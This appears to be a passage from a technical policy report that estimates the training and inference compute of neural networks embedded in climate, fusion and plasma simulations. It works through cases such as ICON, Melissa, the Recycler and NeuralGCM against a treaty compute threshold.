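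Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then tested whether other designs could match that stability. They adapted five architectures from the winners of a public competition and added the 2024 network as a baseline. They trained each of the six architectures in five configurations, with three random starting points per configuration, for a total of 90 networks. In the standard configuration, only the ConvNeXt architecture drifted from the reference climate. With an expanded list of inputs, ConvNeXt had the lowest temperature errors, while the competition's first-place design crashed within ten simulated days. In some cases, whether a run crashed depended only on the random starting point.

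Sarauer and colleagues found the same gap between tests on stored data and coupled runs. With 200,000 training samples, their network scored an R² of 0.67 on stored data (1 would be perfect) and crashed the model after five simulated days. With 20 million samples, the score rose only to 0.74, but the model ran for the full ten years. Even with the larger training set, runs crashed within days without the rule against negative water. The stable version gave global temperature and rainfall close to observations, but its cloud cover was too high at 68.5%, compared with 63.5% observed and 64.4% with the older formula.

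The computing time these networks need varies greatly. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) describes an ocean code, NEMO, coupled to a network that replaces the atmosphere model. For each simulated day, the network takes less than a second on one GPU, while the ocean code takes about 20 seconds on its processors.

| Code | Job of the frozen network | Simulated years per day without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
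| ICON | Replaces the cloud formula | 16 | 5.3 |
| NEMO | Supplies the atmosphere above the ocean | 12 (ocean alone) | 10 |
| Earth system model in the *Retrofitting* paper | Corrects errors in the simulated climate | 12.7 | 1.3 to 8.5, depending on the network |

In ICON, the network made the cloud step 155 times slower and the whole model three times slower, which implies the old formula took only a little over 1% of the running time. Sarauer and colleagues blame unoptimised code that processes cells one at a time, and they cite another group whose cloud network ran 18 times faster than the scheme it replaced. With the slowest network in the table, the Earth system model spends roughly nine-tenths of its time on the neural part of the job, none of which is training.

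### Turbulence in fusion codes

Fusion codes use frozen networks mainly for speed. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, turbulence carries heat and particles from the centre towards the wall. A transport code predicts temperature and density from the centre outwards, and at every step it needs values for the heat and particles that the turbulence carries.

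The most reliable answer comes from a nonlinear gyrokinetic simulation, which follows how particles are distributed over three dimensions of position and two of velocity. It takes far too much computation to repeat at every step. *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence* (2025) notes that researchers routinely use simplified "quasilinear" models instead, chiefly QuaLiKiz and TGLF.

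Even those models are slow when a transport code calls them many thousands of times, so researchers trained networks on their output. *Linear-Stability-Guided Two-Stage Surrogate Model for Nonlinear ITG-TEM Turbulence* (2026) cites the main steps: a QuaLiKiz-based network for real-time modelling in 2015, TGLF-based networks for joint simulations of the plasma's core and edge in 2017, and a broader QuaLiKiz-based network in 2020. *TGLF-WINN* (2025) describes a later TGLF-based network designed to need less training data. A network trained this way reproduces the simplified model's errors and adds its own.

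Recent work goes back to the nonlinear simulations for training data. The 2025 paper on 5D surrogates describes itself as the first attempt to train a network on the full five-dimensional distribution. It reports accurate physical quantities for single-step predictions. However, a transport code needs the turbulence after it has settled, which takes many steps, and errors can build up over those steps. *GKFieldFlow* (2026) presents a network trained on output from the gyrokinetic code CGYRO that predicts both the turbulent fields and the resulting flows of heat and particles. Its introduction describes faster reactor modelling as a prospect.

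*Machine-learning surrogate models for nonlinear energetic-particle transport predictions in ITER* (2026) compares a neural network and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty) with simulations of the fastest particles in ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. The simulations came from a code called FAR3d. Each model reproduced the results in a few seconds, using five to six orders of magnitude less computation than the simulations. Both captured the peak transport in most cases but visibly missed it in a small number. These comparisons used stored results, and the climate work gives reason for caution about how such a network would behave inside a running plasma code.

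### How a neural operator works

The ICON network takes a fixed list of eight numbers and returns seven. A neural operator learns to map a whole input field to a solution field, such as today's map of ocean temperature to tomorrow's. It can also accept a finer or coarser grid than the one used in training, though it may be less accurate.

The Fourier neural operator, which dates from 2020, does this by treating a field as a sum of waves. A small entry network first turns the values at each grid point into a longer list of numbers called channels, say 32 of them. Each layer then works as follows:

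1. A fast Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions.
2. The layer keeps a fixed number of the longest waves and discards the rest.
3. For each remaining wave, it multiplies the 32 channel values by a 32 by 32 matrix of weights. Every wave has its own matrix.
4. An inverse transform turns the waves back into values at the grid points.
5. Separately, the layer multiplies the original 32 values at each point by one more matrix, the same at every point, and adds the result. This lets through fine detail that the second step removed.
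6. A simple nonlinear function then acts on every value. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear one.

In symbols, a layer turns the field v into

v′(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[ R · F(v) ](x) ),

where F is the Fourier transform, R the weights for the waves, W the shared matrix and σ the nonlinear function. The weights in R belong to waves rather than to grid points, and for that reason the same network can run on different grids. After the last layer, a small exit network turns the channels back into physical quantities.

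Suppose the field has 128 by 128 points and each layer keeps 288 waves out of roughly 8,300. One layer then costs approximately:

| Part of the layer | Operations in a forward pass | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transforms, there and back | 3.7 × 10^7 | 0 |
| Multiplying the waves by R | 2.4 × 10^6 | 590,000 |
| Multiplying every point by W | 3.4 × 10^7 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the weights are in R, which accounts for about 3% of the arithmetic. Four such layers take about 2.9 × 10^8 operations. The language-model formula fails here, as it did for the ocean network. With each field counted as one token, it gives a count about sixty times too low. To count a neural operator's operations from its architecture, an officer needs the grid size and the number of channels as well as the number of weights.

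A full training pass takes about 8.7 × 10^8 operations here, so training on ten thousand pairs of fields, 500 times each, would take about 4.4 × 10^15. Once trained, the network needs only the forward pass, which takes 2.9 × 10^8 operations per call. On a large machine the transforms can be slower than expected from their operation count, because each wave depends on every point of the field. If the field is spread over many nodes, they have to exchange data for every transform.

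### Counting a frozen network's operations

For a network like the one in ICON, which uses each weight once per grid cell, the operations in a simulation are

inference = 2 × P × cells × steps,

where P is the number of weights. The cell count follows from the grid. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so cells 80 km wide make about 80,000 columns. Assume that the network runs at 40 levels in each column and that a time step lasts ten minutes. Ten simulated years then take

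2 × 340,248 × 3,200,000 × 525,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

The measured running time makes this estimate plausible. The network added about three hours per simulated year on 1,536 processor cores, so the estimate implies about 7 billion operations a second on each core, which a modern core can do. The estimate is a little high if the code skips part of the network in inactive cells.

The training took far less. Sarauer and colleagues chose the version trained on 20 million samples for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), and so

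training = 6 × 340,248 × 20,000,000 × 50 ≈ 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP.

The simulation therefore performs about 560 times as many network operations as the training did, and it overtakes the training within its first simulated week. The size of the network cancels out of this comparison. What matters is how often the simulation calls the network relative to the number of training passes:

inference ÷ training = calls ÷ (3 × training passes).

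ICON calls its network once for every cell at every step. The Fourier operator handles its whole field in one call per step, so simulating ten years at ten-minute steps takes only 525,600 calls. Those calls use about 1.5 × 10^14 operations in total, a small fraction of the number used to train the operator.

As with the atomic simulation on Summit, inference alone can pass a treaty threshold. Suppose a climate model called a network of ICON's size in every cell, with 5 km cells and 40-second steps, the settings of the simulation that supplied the ICON training data. It would have 256 times as many cells and take 15 times as many steps as the coarser ICON model. The model would perform 10^22 network operations, the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, in about 23 simulated years. Training the network beforehand would take about one five-millionth as many operations. If an agreement also counted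 the compute used to run trained models, as some researchers want, it would cover ordinary climate projections of this kind.

### Where the earlier training counts

The 2.0 × 10^15 operations belong to the training run that produced the weights. The simulation that later uses them is not part of that run, even under the MIRI draft's broad definition. The training and the simulation may differ in date, centre and country. If twenty groups run the same frozen network in their own models, the training still counts once.

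Sometimes a single file separates a network's training from its later use. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a network for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. The researchers trained it on 34 days of output from a global simulation, tested it on four more, and saved its weights to a file for the climate model CAM6 to read. Everything before the file counts as training, and a run that only reads the file adds no training to the count.

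The earlier training is often larger than the final network suggests, because groups can discover instability only by running the coupled model. Sarauer and colleagues compared ten versions that differed in size or amount of data. If all ten trained for 50 epochs, together they took about 1.6 × 10^16 operations, nearly eight times as many as the chosen version. That total excludes a search for good settings. Lin and colleagues trained 90 networks, each for 12 epochs on 69.8 million atmospheric columns. If every network had 10 million weights and used each of them at all 60 levels of a column, the whole study would take about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is below 10^22 even if an agreement treated all 90 as one training run.

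### When a network stops being frozen

Corrections to a network's output, like the rule against negative water, leave it frozen, because they do not touch the weights.

Whether tuning counts as training is less clear. After coupling their network, Sarauer and colleagues adjusted 15 settings in the rest of ICON, including those for turbulence and convection, by running month-long simulations and comparing them with observations. The network's weights stayed fixed, so this tuning did not train it. But the MIRI draft's definition of training includes search methods, so a strict inspector who treated the whole coupled code as one "AI" could count every trial simulation as training. A drafter can prevent this by referring to a network's parameters rather than an AI's.

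Shao and Adcroft (2024), in *An online, continuous learning framework for training surrogates of ocean models*, proposed continuing to train a network during an ocean simulation. They trained a network to predict how water moves between the cells of a simplified MOM6 ocean. It reproduced the transport to within about 1% and ran about 20 times faster on one GPU than the original calculation did on 128 processors. They planned to alternate several steps of the ordinary solver with one long step from the network, and to keep fine-tuning the network for its next stretch of predictions. The job would have a learning component from the first of those parameter updates.

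Training during a simulation can be a small part of the network's computation. If the ICON network also trained on one batch of 4,096 cells at each time step, the updates would take about 8.4 × 10^9 operations per step, compared with 2.2 × 10^12 for its predictions. Over ten simulated years, the updates would add about 4.4 × 10^15 FLOP, twice as much as the original training. An officer who counted all of the network's operations as training would overstate the training total by a factor of about 260.

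## Networks trained while the simulation runs

Most of the frozen networks in climate and fusion codes learned from files that an earlier simulation had saved to disk. In the ocean job, the network learns while the simulation is still running, from results that exist only in memory, often for a few minutes. This is in-situ training, which researchers also call online training, streaming or continual learning. Many say "in transit" when the data move to a separate program for training.

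### Why scientists train during the run

The most common reason to train a network while the simulation runs is that the output is too large to store. *The Artificial Scientist* (Kelling, Bolea and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme example, a simulation on Frontier of two plasma streams that slide past each other and form vortices. On a quarter of the machine, the positions and momenta of all the particles would fill about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at every time step. The file system can accept about 10 terabytes a second, so saving one step would take 100 seconds, while computing it takes a second or less. A full run of a few thousand steps could produce about 10 exabytes (10,000 petabytes). Scientists normally discard nearly all of this kind of output.

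Streaming also gives the network more varied examples, because the simulation can keep producing new ones. A network that reads the same small stored dataset many times starts to memorise it and does worse on new cases, which is called overfitting.

Stored data are often coarse in time as well, because ocean modellers usually save averages or occasional snapshots, which can hide fast processes. To avoid this loss, Shao's *An online, continuous learning framework for training surrogates of ocean models* describes training a surrogate on individual time steps streamed from a global MOM6 simulation with quarter-degree cells, about 28 km wide at the equator. Shao reports that this can produce a smaller network that imitates the ocean model more faithfully. The summary gives no network size, chip count or training time, so an officer would need the job's records to estimate its training compute.

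A simulation produces its results in order, and a network that sees only the latest ones tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In-situ frameworks reduce this forgetting with a buffer, an area of memory holding a mixture of recent and older samples. The buffer also affects the count, because the same sample can go through the network several times.

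### Melissa: many simulations, one training server

Melissa is an open-source framework from a group in Grenoble that trains one network on the output of thousands of simulations. Meyer, Schouler and colleagues (2023), in *High Throughput Training of Deep Surrogates from Large Ensemble Runs*, describe how it works:

1. A launcher program requests nodes from the scheduler and starts a training server, which holds a copy of the network on each of its GPUs.
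2. The server draws a different set of input values for each simulation. The launcher starts as many copies of the simulation code as the available nodes allow and starts more as those finish.
3. After each time step, a simulation assembles its result, usually converts it from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers and sends it straight to the server's memory. It sends each new result to the next GPU in turn, so that every GPU receives a mixture.
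4. On the server, one part of the program puts incoming results into a buffer. Another part draws random batches from the buffer, makes the forward and backward passes, averages the gradients across the GPUs and updates the weights.
5. When the last simulation has finished, the server works through what remains in the buffer and stops.

An earlier Melissa paper, from 2023, trained networks at a small scale using a simpler buffer that supplied samples in random order but used each one only once. The newer buffer, which Meyer and colleagues call the Reservoir, keeps samples after their first use and deletes a random used one when it needs space. It never deletes unused samples, so if it fills up with them, the simulations have to wait, but training can continue.

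The team tested the buffers on a simple problem, the spread of heat across a rectangular plate. Each simulation had a million grid points and 100 time steps, and the network learned to predict the temperature across the plate from the time and five starting and edge temperatures. They ran 250 simulations, which produced 25,000 samples.

| How the network received its data | Error on new simulations, 1 GPU | Samples a second, 1 GPU | Samples a second, 4 GPUs |
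|---|---|---|---|
| From disk, each sample once | 83 | 13 | 43 |
| Streamed, in order of arrival | 391 | 118 | 100 |
| Streamed, in random order, each sample once | 135 | 114 | 96 |
| Streamed, with the Reservoir | 80 | 148 | 476 |

Without reusing samples, the GPUs could train no faster than the simulations produced data. Training slowed each time one group of simulations ended before the next had started, and adding GPUs did not speed it up. With the Reservoir on one GPU, the network used most samples a couple of times and a few as many as eight times.

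In the largest experiment, 20,000 simulations ran 512 at a time on 5,120 processor cores and streamed 8 terabytes of data to four GPUs. Simulation and training together took 1.97 hours. For comparison, the team trained the same network for 100 epochs on the 250 stored simulations, with the same number of batches. This run took over 24 hours, and its error on new simulations was nearly twice as high. The accuracy gain is plausible because the streamed data contained 80 times as many samples. The speed gain depends partly on how quickly the comparison run could read its files, and the team acknowledges that faster loading methods exist.

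The online run cost about €64 at the computing centre's rates. The four GPUs account for about €3 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for simulations of the heat equation. A rule that treated the whole job as training would therefore mostly count simulation work.

Newer versions of the workflow can contain more than one learning component. In *Learning Where to Simulate*, Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate on streamed data while training a second network that chooses the inputs for the next simulations. The second network runs on its own GPU and adds only about 0.2% to the running time, so an officer comparing running times would not notice it. Its GPU still belongs in the count because the network's parameters change throughout the job.

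### SmartSim: a database between solver and trainer

In Melissa, the simulations send their data directly to the training server. SmartSim, the library that connected a frozen network to the MOM6 ocean code, puts an in-memory database between the two programs. Balin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *In Situ Framework for Coupling Simulation and Machine Learning*, used it for training on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne:

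1. A short Python program starts the database, the simulation and the training program through the scheduler.
2. Each process of the simulation sends its part of the latest result to the database, under a label that can include the process number and the time step.
3. At the start of each epoch, each training process picks some of these pieces at random and copies them to its GPU.
4. The training program updates the weights, averaging gradients across all the GPUs, and goes back to the database for more.
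5. Once the network is good enough, the simulation can load it into the same database and use it as a frozen network for the rest of the run.

The two programs never communicate directly, so neither has to wait for the other except at the beginning, when the database is still empty.

The team used this to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. They wanted to compress data from a turbulent flow during the run so that a scientist could keep many more snapshots. A fluid code called PHASTA simulated air moving over a flat plate on a grid of 36 million elements. On each of the job's 40 nodes, 24 processor cores ran the simulation, eight ran the database and four GPUs trained the network, for a total of 160 GPUs.

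Training ran for 500 epochs over 333 seconds, with about 20 epochs for each new snapshot. Fetching data took just over 1% of that time, and waiting for the first snapshot and other overhead took another 4%. Sending the data took 0.12 seconds of the simulation's roughly 500. The network compressed the flow by a factor of 1,700, but the reconstructed flow was off by about 10%. Compressing by a factor of only 340 gave no meaningful improvement, and the team did not know why. The experiment is better evidence that in-situ training can add little overhead than that scientists can rely on this network.

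These overheads depend on where the database runs. When every node ran a copy of the database, the transfer time stayed the same up to 448 nodes. When the database ran on separate nodes, the transfer time rose quickly as the simulation grew, and keeping it steady took about as many database nodes as simulation nodes.

### Plasma simulations on Frontier

A group around the Helmholtz research centre in Dresden has been working on in-situ training since at least 2021, when Makdani, Poeschel and colleagues reported a proof of principle in *In-situ ML-based surrogate model training via continual learning and streaming*. They trained an autoencoder on data streamed from the plasma code PIConGPU, without writing the data to disk.

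By 2025 the group had moved to Frontier. Each Frontier node has four AMD GPUs, each made of two chips that programs treat as separate devices. Kelling and colleagues gave four of a node's eight chips to the simulation and four to the training program. Their network had to use the radiation given off by particles in the plasma to work out how the particles were moving. Physicists cannot do this directly because different motions can produce the same radiation.

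Each training chip kept the ten latest samples and up to twenty older ones, and each batch combined four recent samples with four older ones. The training program could process many batches per time step, and the simulation could be held back if necessary. The group tried up to 96 batches per time step, and the network learned successfully with up to about 48. It predicted the average motion in the undisturbed plasma well but was less accurate in the vortices.

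The training ran on 8 to 96 nodes, or 32 to 384 training chips. A separate test across nearly all of Frontier sent data at 20 to 30 terabytes a second, two to three times the file system's speed. The receiving program discarded the data, so the test shows only that the network hardware could carry data at that rate.

In *The Recycler*, Rao, Berrill and colleagues (2026) extended the method to many simulations at once. They simulated a type of particle accelerator in which a laser pulse drives a wave through plasma and the wave accelerates electrons. In the largest job, 256 simulations ran on 1,024 nodes and supplied data to 256 training chips on another 32 nodes. Each simulation published its electric and magnetic fields and currents at every tenth time step, about 138 terabytes over its lifetime. It saved only 11 snapshots to disk, a thousandth as much data. When a simulation ended, a supervising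 program started another with new laser settings, so that its training chip always had fresh data.

The group presents this as the first in-transit training from several parallel simulations on an exascale machine, one that can do at least 10^18 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2023, Melissa had already combined hundreds of simultaneous simulations with one training server, on a smaller machine and with much simpler physics.

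After training, the group froze the network and used its internal representation to predict the average energy of the accelerated electrons from only the first half of each simulation. The prediction model reached an R² of about 0.59 on simulations it had not seen. A physicist's estimate from snapshots of the whole run was about as accurate. This was a modest test, because the prediction model learned from only 77 simulations.

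The job used eleven times as many nodes as the largest run by Kelling and colleagues but trained on fewer chips, 256 instead of 384. The total size of a coupled job therefore doesn't reliably indicate how large its learning component is. The terminology can also mislead, because Rao and colleagues repeatedly call their network a "frontier model", a term that AI policy uses for the most capable general systems. The part of their network that reads the plasma data has two layers and has learned only about fields and currents.

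### Reading training time from three layouts

The hardware formula needs the number of training chips and the time they spent training. How easily an officer can find those two numbers depends on where the training program runs.

Training is easiest to count when it runs on separate nodes. Melissa normally runs its training server and each simulation in their own jobs, so the scheduler's records show the training chips separately. Rao and colleagues had also planned to use separate jobs, but on Frontier, programs in different jobs cannot make the fast, direct memory-to-memory connections that the streaming depends on. The scheduler also couldn't guarantee that the simulations and the training would run at the same time. For both reasons, the team ran everything as steps of a single job. A rule requiring training to run in its own job would have ruled out this experiment in its current form,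 but records for each job step would have easily identified the 32 training nodes.

The recorded hours include idle time even when training runs on separate nodes. Meyer and colleagues at first requested GPU nodes before CPU nodes. The CPU queue was much busier, so the training server sat idle for long periods until they reversed the order.

If the two programs share nodes but use different chips, the officer needs a record of which chips each program used. Centres that charge by the node-hour may not have this in their accounts. For the plasma runs by Kelling and colleagues, counting whole nodes as training would double the count. The programs were easier to separate on Polaris, because the simulation ran only on CPUs and the training only on GPUs. But the job held all 160 GPUs throughout, and the simulation spent about 500 seconds solving its equations, compared with 333 seconds for the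 training. Using the simulation's running time would therefore overstate the training time by half.

Some codes alternate between simulation and training on the same chip. Balin and colleagues call this "in line" and cite two earlier groups that trained or fitted models this way. It saves time because no data has to cross the network. In their speed test of a frozen image-recognition network, calling it directly from the simulation program was two to nearly five times faster than calling it through SmartSim. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of software for such jobs, notes that programs coupled this tightly are harder to change separately or move to another machine.

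This layout is the worst for the officer because the scheduler records one program on one set of chips. Suppose the ocean job had trained in line, with all 256 chips spending an eighth of their time on the network. The training would still have used 768 H100-hours, the same as 32 dedicated chips over a day, but the log would show only the job's total of 6,144. To separate training from simulation, the program itself would have to record when each period of training began and ended.

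A fixed schedule of updates would help in that case. The algorithm in *In Situ Training of Implicit Neural Compressors for Scientific Simulations* (2025) runs up to a set number of training cycles each time the simulation delivers a new snapshot. Multiplying the number of snapshots by that limit gives the maximum number of parameter updates, so an officer would not need to time them. With the batch size and the network's structure as well, the officer could then use the architecture method.

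Waiting and data transfer make chip-time an unreliable measure of training in every layout. The table compares two set-ups on the same chips and shows how much longer the slower one took per batch or sample.

| Experiment | Slower set-up | Faster set-up | Extra chip-time for each batch or sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, 4 GPUs | Samples in order of arrival | The Reservoir | 4.8 times |
| Recycler, one node, data from disk only | Original data loading | After software fixes | 7.5 times |
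| Recycler, many nodes | 256 training chips | 8 training chips | 3.2 times |
| Kelling and colleagues | 384 training chips | 32 training chips | 2.9 times |

Within each of the two Recycler comparisons, the network's arithmetic per batch was the same. In one, a training step on a single node fell from 1.65 to 0.22 seconds after the team fixed its data loading. In the other, the chips had to average their gradients after every batch, which takes longer with more chips. With utilisation fixed at 50%, the hardware formula would count each delay as extra training. Two Recycler runs of the same size also differed by 12% in average time per step, and the team could not explain why.

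The comparison is less straightforward for Kelling and colleagues. Part of their slowdown came from comparing data across all the training chips, which they programmed in a simple way that repeated some calculations on different nodes. Those repeated calculations were part of the training computation, but a formula based on the number of weights would not count them.

*In-Transit Data Transport Strategies for Coupled AI-Simulation Workflow Patterns* (2025) describes a test program for the Aurora supercomputer that imitates a fluid simulation coupled to a neural network. A small substitute network replaces the real one and runs at a speed set to match the real training time of 0.061 seconds per iteration. After 5,000 iterations, or about five minutes, the training program sends the simulation a signal to stop. A log of chips and seconds could look the same for both networks, although they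 do different amounts of arithmetic.

### One real job, counted both ways

The large Melissa run is a good case for a worked estimate because Meyer and colleagues published the number of GPUs, the running time, the training speed and the layers of the network. It used four Nvidia V100s, a model from 2017 that can do up to 125 × 10^12 operations a second in FP16 and 15.7 × 10^12 in FP32. The run took 1.97 hours, or 7,092 seconds. With the usual 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

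4 × 7,092 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The architecture method needs the number of weights and the number of samples passed through the network. The network takes in six numbers, passes them through two layers of 256 units and produces a million temperatures. Nearly all its connections are between the last 256 units and the million outputs, so it has about 257 million weights. Meyer and colleagues report 514 million, twice as many, and the layers they describe do not account for the difference.

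The simulations produced 2 million different samples, but the Reservoir repeated some of them. At the reported average of 476.7 samples a second, the GPUs would have processed about 3.4 million in 1.97 hours. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the average leaves out pauses for testing the network. This network uses each weight once per sample, so the formula for language models works here, with samples in place of tokens:

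6 × (257 × 10^6) × (3.4 × 10^6) ≈ 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP.

| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Share of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, FP16 peak | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Hardware, FP32 peak | 2.2 × 10^17 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Architecture, 514 million weights | 1.0 × 10^16 | 1 in 1 million |
| Architecture, 257 million weights | 5.2 × 10^15 | 1 in 1.9 million |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of about 340, far more than the factor of four to five in the ocean job. The number format accounts for a factor of eight. The simulations sent 32-bit data, and the network almost certainly trained in 32 bits too, so the chips could not have reached their FP16 peak.

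The remaining factor of 43 comes from utilisation. The architecture count implies that each GPU worked at about 1.2% of its FP32 peak instead of 50%. Waiting for the simulations is unlikely to be the cause, because the Reservoir kept the GPUs supplied. The shape of the network is a more likely cause. After every ten samples, each GPU had to rewrite all 257 million weights, along with the records that the training method keeps for each weight. The arithmetic for ten samples would take about 1 millisecond at peak speed, but the updates came about 84 milliseconds apart. Most of that time must have gone to moving data, including assembling the batches and exchanging about a gigabyte of gradients between the GPUs. The exchange was probably a small part of it, since a single GPU, with nothing to exchange, still needed 68 milliseconds per update.

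The architecture formula also omits the work of updating the weights, which takes roughly a dozen operations per weight with Adam, the optimizer the team used. Drafters can usually ignore this, because a large batch uses each weight many times before changing it. With ten samples per update, it adds about a fifth to the total.

Even by the largest estimate, the run is far below the threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which the four GPUs would take 15 months of continuous training to reach. The team used 4,770 GPU-hours on the whole project, including preparation and test runs, about 600 times as many as on this run. If an inspector counted every experiment as part of one training run, the total would be 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 50% of the FP16 peak, about a ninth of the threshold.

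The largest Recycler job comes much closer to the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold, but mainly because of its physics simulation. One Frontier chip can do up to about 190 × 10^12 FP16 operations a second, and the job had a five-hour limit. The capacity ceiling for all 1,056 nodes is 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold, but for the 32 training nodes alone it is 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about an eleventh of the threshold. The group also ran a chain of smaller jobs, each continuing from the network saved by the previous one. If the number of training nodes doubled at each stage, the ceiling for the training in all the reported runs together is about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, still below the threshold.

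## Training through a differentiable simulator

In a Melissa or Recycler job, the simulation only supplies training examples. The backward pass runs from the error through the network's layers and stops at the data, so it does not depend on how the simulation produced them. A differentiable simulator can also calculate how its result would change if its inputs changed slightly. A network inside such a simulator can learn from an error measured many time steps later, because the backward pass continues through the physics calculations.

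Climate modellers hope that training through the solver will prevent crashes like those Sarauer and colleagues had with ICON, because it exposes a network to the slightly wrong states that its own earlier predictions produce.

### The gradient over two time steps

Suppose that at every time step the code adds a network's correction to the solver's result. With u for the state of the simulated system and θ for the network's weights, two steps are

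u₁ = solve(u₀) + net(u₀, θ)

u₂ = solve(u₁) + net(u₁, θ)

The program compares u₂ with a reference, such as observed weather, and calculates an error E. The weights affect E by two routes. The second correction changes u₂ directly. The first correction changes u₁, and the solver and the network then both start their second step from that altered state. The chain rule adds the two routes together:

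dE/dθ = ∂E/∂u₂ · [ ∂net(u₁)/∂θ + ( ∂solve/∂u₁ + ∂net/∂u₁ ) · ∂net(u₀)/∂θ ]

The term ∂solve/∂u₁ comes entirely from the physics solver. It describes, for example, how a slightly warmer patch of water after one step would change the currents after the next. In a run of K steps, the first correction's effect on the error passes through K − 1 of these terms.

Each term, written out in full, would be a table with a row and a column for every number in the state, which is far too big to store. The program instead starts from ∂E/∂u₂, a list only as long as the state, and carries it back one step at a time. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Um, Brand and colleagues, 2020) reports that this typically takes about as much computation as running the solver forward.

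The backward pass also needs the intermediate states from the forward run, and over hundreds of steps these may not fit in memory. *AEGIS* (2026), a differentiable model of the Martian atmosphere, avoids storing them all by recalculating some during the backward pass. Two groups could therefore compute the same update with different numbers of operations, depending on how much memory their chips have.

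### Correcting a fluid solver

Um and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the method. They simulated fluid flows on a coarse grid and trained small convolutional networks, typically ten layers deep, to correct the errors that the coarse grid caused. The reference solutions came from a grid four times finer. For a flow past a cylinder, they trained the same architecture in several ways:

| Training method | Mean error in velocity |
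|---|---|
| No network | 0.146 |
| On stored runs of the coarse solver | 0.049 |
| On stored runs with a precomputed correction | 0.031 |
| Through 32 steps of the solver | 0.013 |

The gain from training through the solver depends on how predictable the flow is. For a fluid driven by buoyancy, training through 128 steps cut the error by about 60%, compared with 29% for training on stored runs. For a flow stirred by random forces, training through the solver gave no real advantage, because the network could not learn to anticipate future forces.

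Um and colleagues also timed the training for the buoyancy case. With the same number of network weights each time, one update took 0.21 seconds through 2 steps, 0.42 through 4 and 1.25 through 16. An officer who knew only the number of weights and updates could therefore be wrong by a factor of six or more.

### How NeuralGCM works

The best-known example at full scale is NeuralGCM, a model of the global atmosphere from Google. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, described it first, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in July 2024. It has two main parts:

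- The dynamical core solves the equations for the large-scale motion of the air. It tracks seven quantities: two that describe the wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. The team wrote it in JAX, a Python library that can derive a program's backward pass automatically.
- The learned physics is a neural network that works on one vertical column of air at a time. It receives the state of the column along with sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice, and returns rates of change that stand for clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion. Every column uses the same weights, plus a short list of learned numbers for its own location.

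Two further networks help to convert weather data into the model's internal form and back again.

The core takes a step every 12 minutes of simulated time on the coarsest grid (2.8°, or roughly 300 km) and every 3.75 minutes on the finest (0.7°). The network's output changes more slowly, so the program calls the network every 60 or 30 minutes and reuses the last output in between. This also shortens the backward pass.

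Kochkov and colleagues trained the model on historical weather and lengthened the forecasts as it improved, because early in training it could not predict several days ahead. The 0.7° model began with 6-hour forecasts and reached 60 hours in seven stages over 25,000 updates. At 60 hours, the gradient passes back through 960 solver steps and 120 network calls. A separate version that produces ensembles (sets of slightly different forecasts that show the uncertainty) was trained on forecasts of up to five days. Limiting a 2.8° model to training forecasts of 12 hours or less increased its errors and made it much less stable, and a model trained on one-hour forecasts became unstable within days.

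The changing forecast length also affects the count. The 0.7° model's forecasts averaged about 40 hours over the whole run. An officer who used the starting length would underestimate the operations by a factor of almost seven, and one who used the final length would overestimate them by half.

After the main training, the team froze everything except the network that converts the results back into weather data, and trained that network for another 4,000 updates. The error no longer had to pass through the solver, because this network acts on the solver's finished output. The physics code still ran, but only to supply examples, as in a Melissa job.

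The results were good for weather and mixed for climate. In forecasts of one to three days, the 0.7° model was about as accurate as GraphCast, Google DeepMind's purely learned weather model. The ensemble version had lower errors than the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for almost all variables and lead times up to 15 days. Of 37 two-year climate simulations at 1.4°, 35 remained stable, but only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations at 2.8° did. With the sea surface 4 °C warmer, the model's response differed from what climate scientists expect. However, in *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning‐physics global atmosphere model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that its global-average responses to uniform warming were similar to those of physics-based models, although NeuralGCM overestimated the effects of El Niño.

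### What the training cost

Kochkov and colleagues report the chips they used and their training times, but not operation counts. The last column below gives estimated counts from the hardware formula, assuming 50% utilisation and peak 16-bit speeds of 275 × 10^12 operations a second for Google's TPU v4 chip and 197 × 10^12 for the TPU v5e.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Training time | Hardware estimate (FLOP) |
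|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8° | 14.5 million | 16 TPU v4 | 1 day | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| 1.4° | 18.3 million | 16 TPU v4 | 1 week | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 1.4°, ensemble | 11.5 million | 128 TPU v5e | 10 days | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 0.7° | 31.1 million | 256 TPU v4 | 3 weeks | 6.4 × 10^22 |

Two of the four runs exceed the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22. Their networks have 11.5 million and 31.1 million weights, compared with 3.8 billion in the European Commission's example language model.

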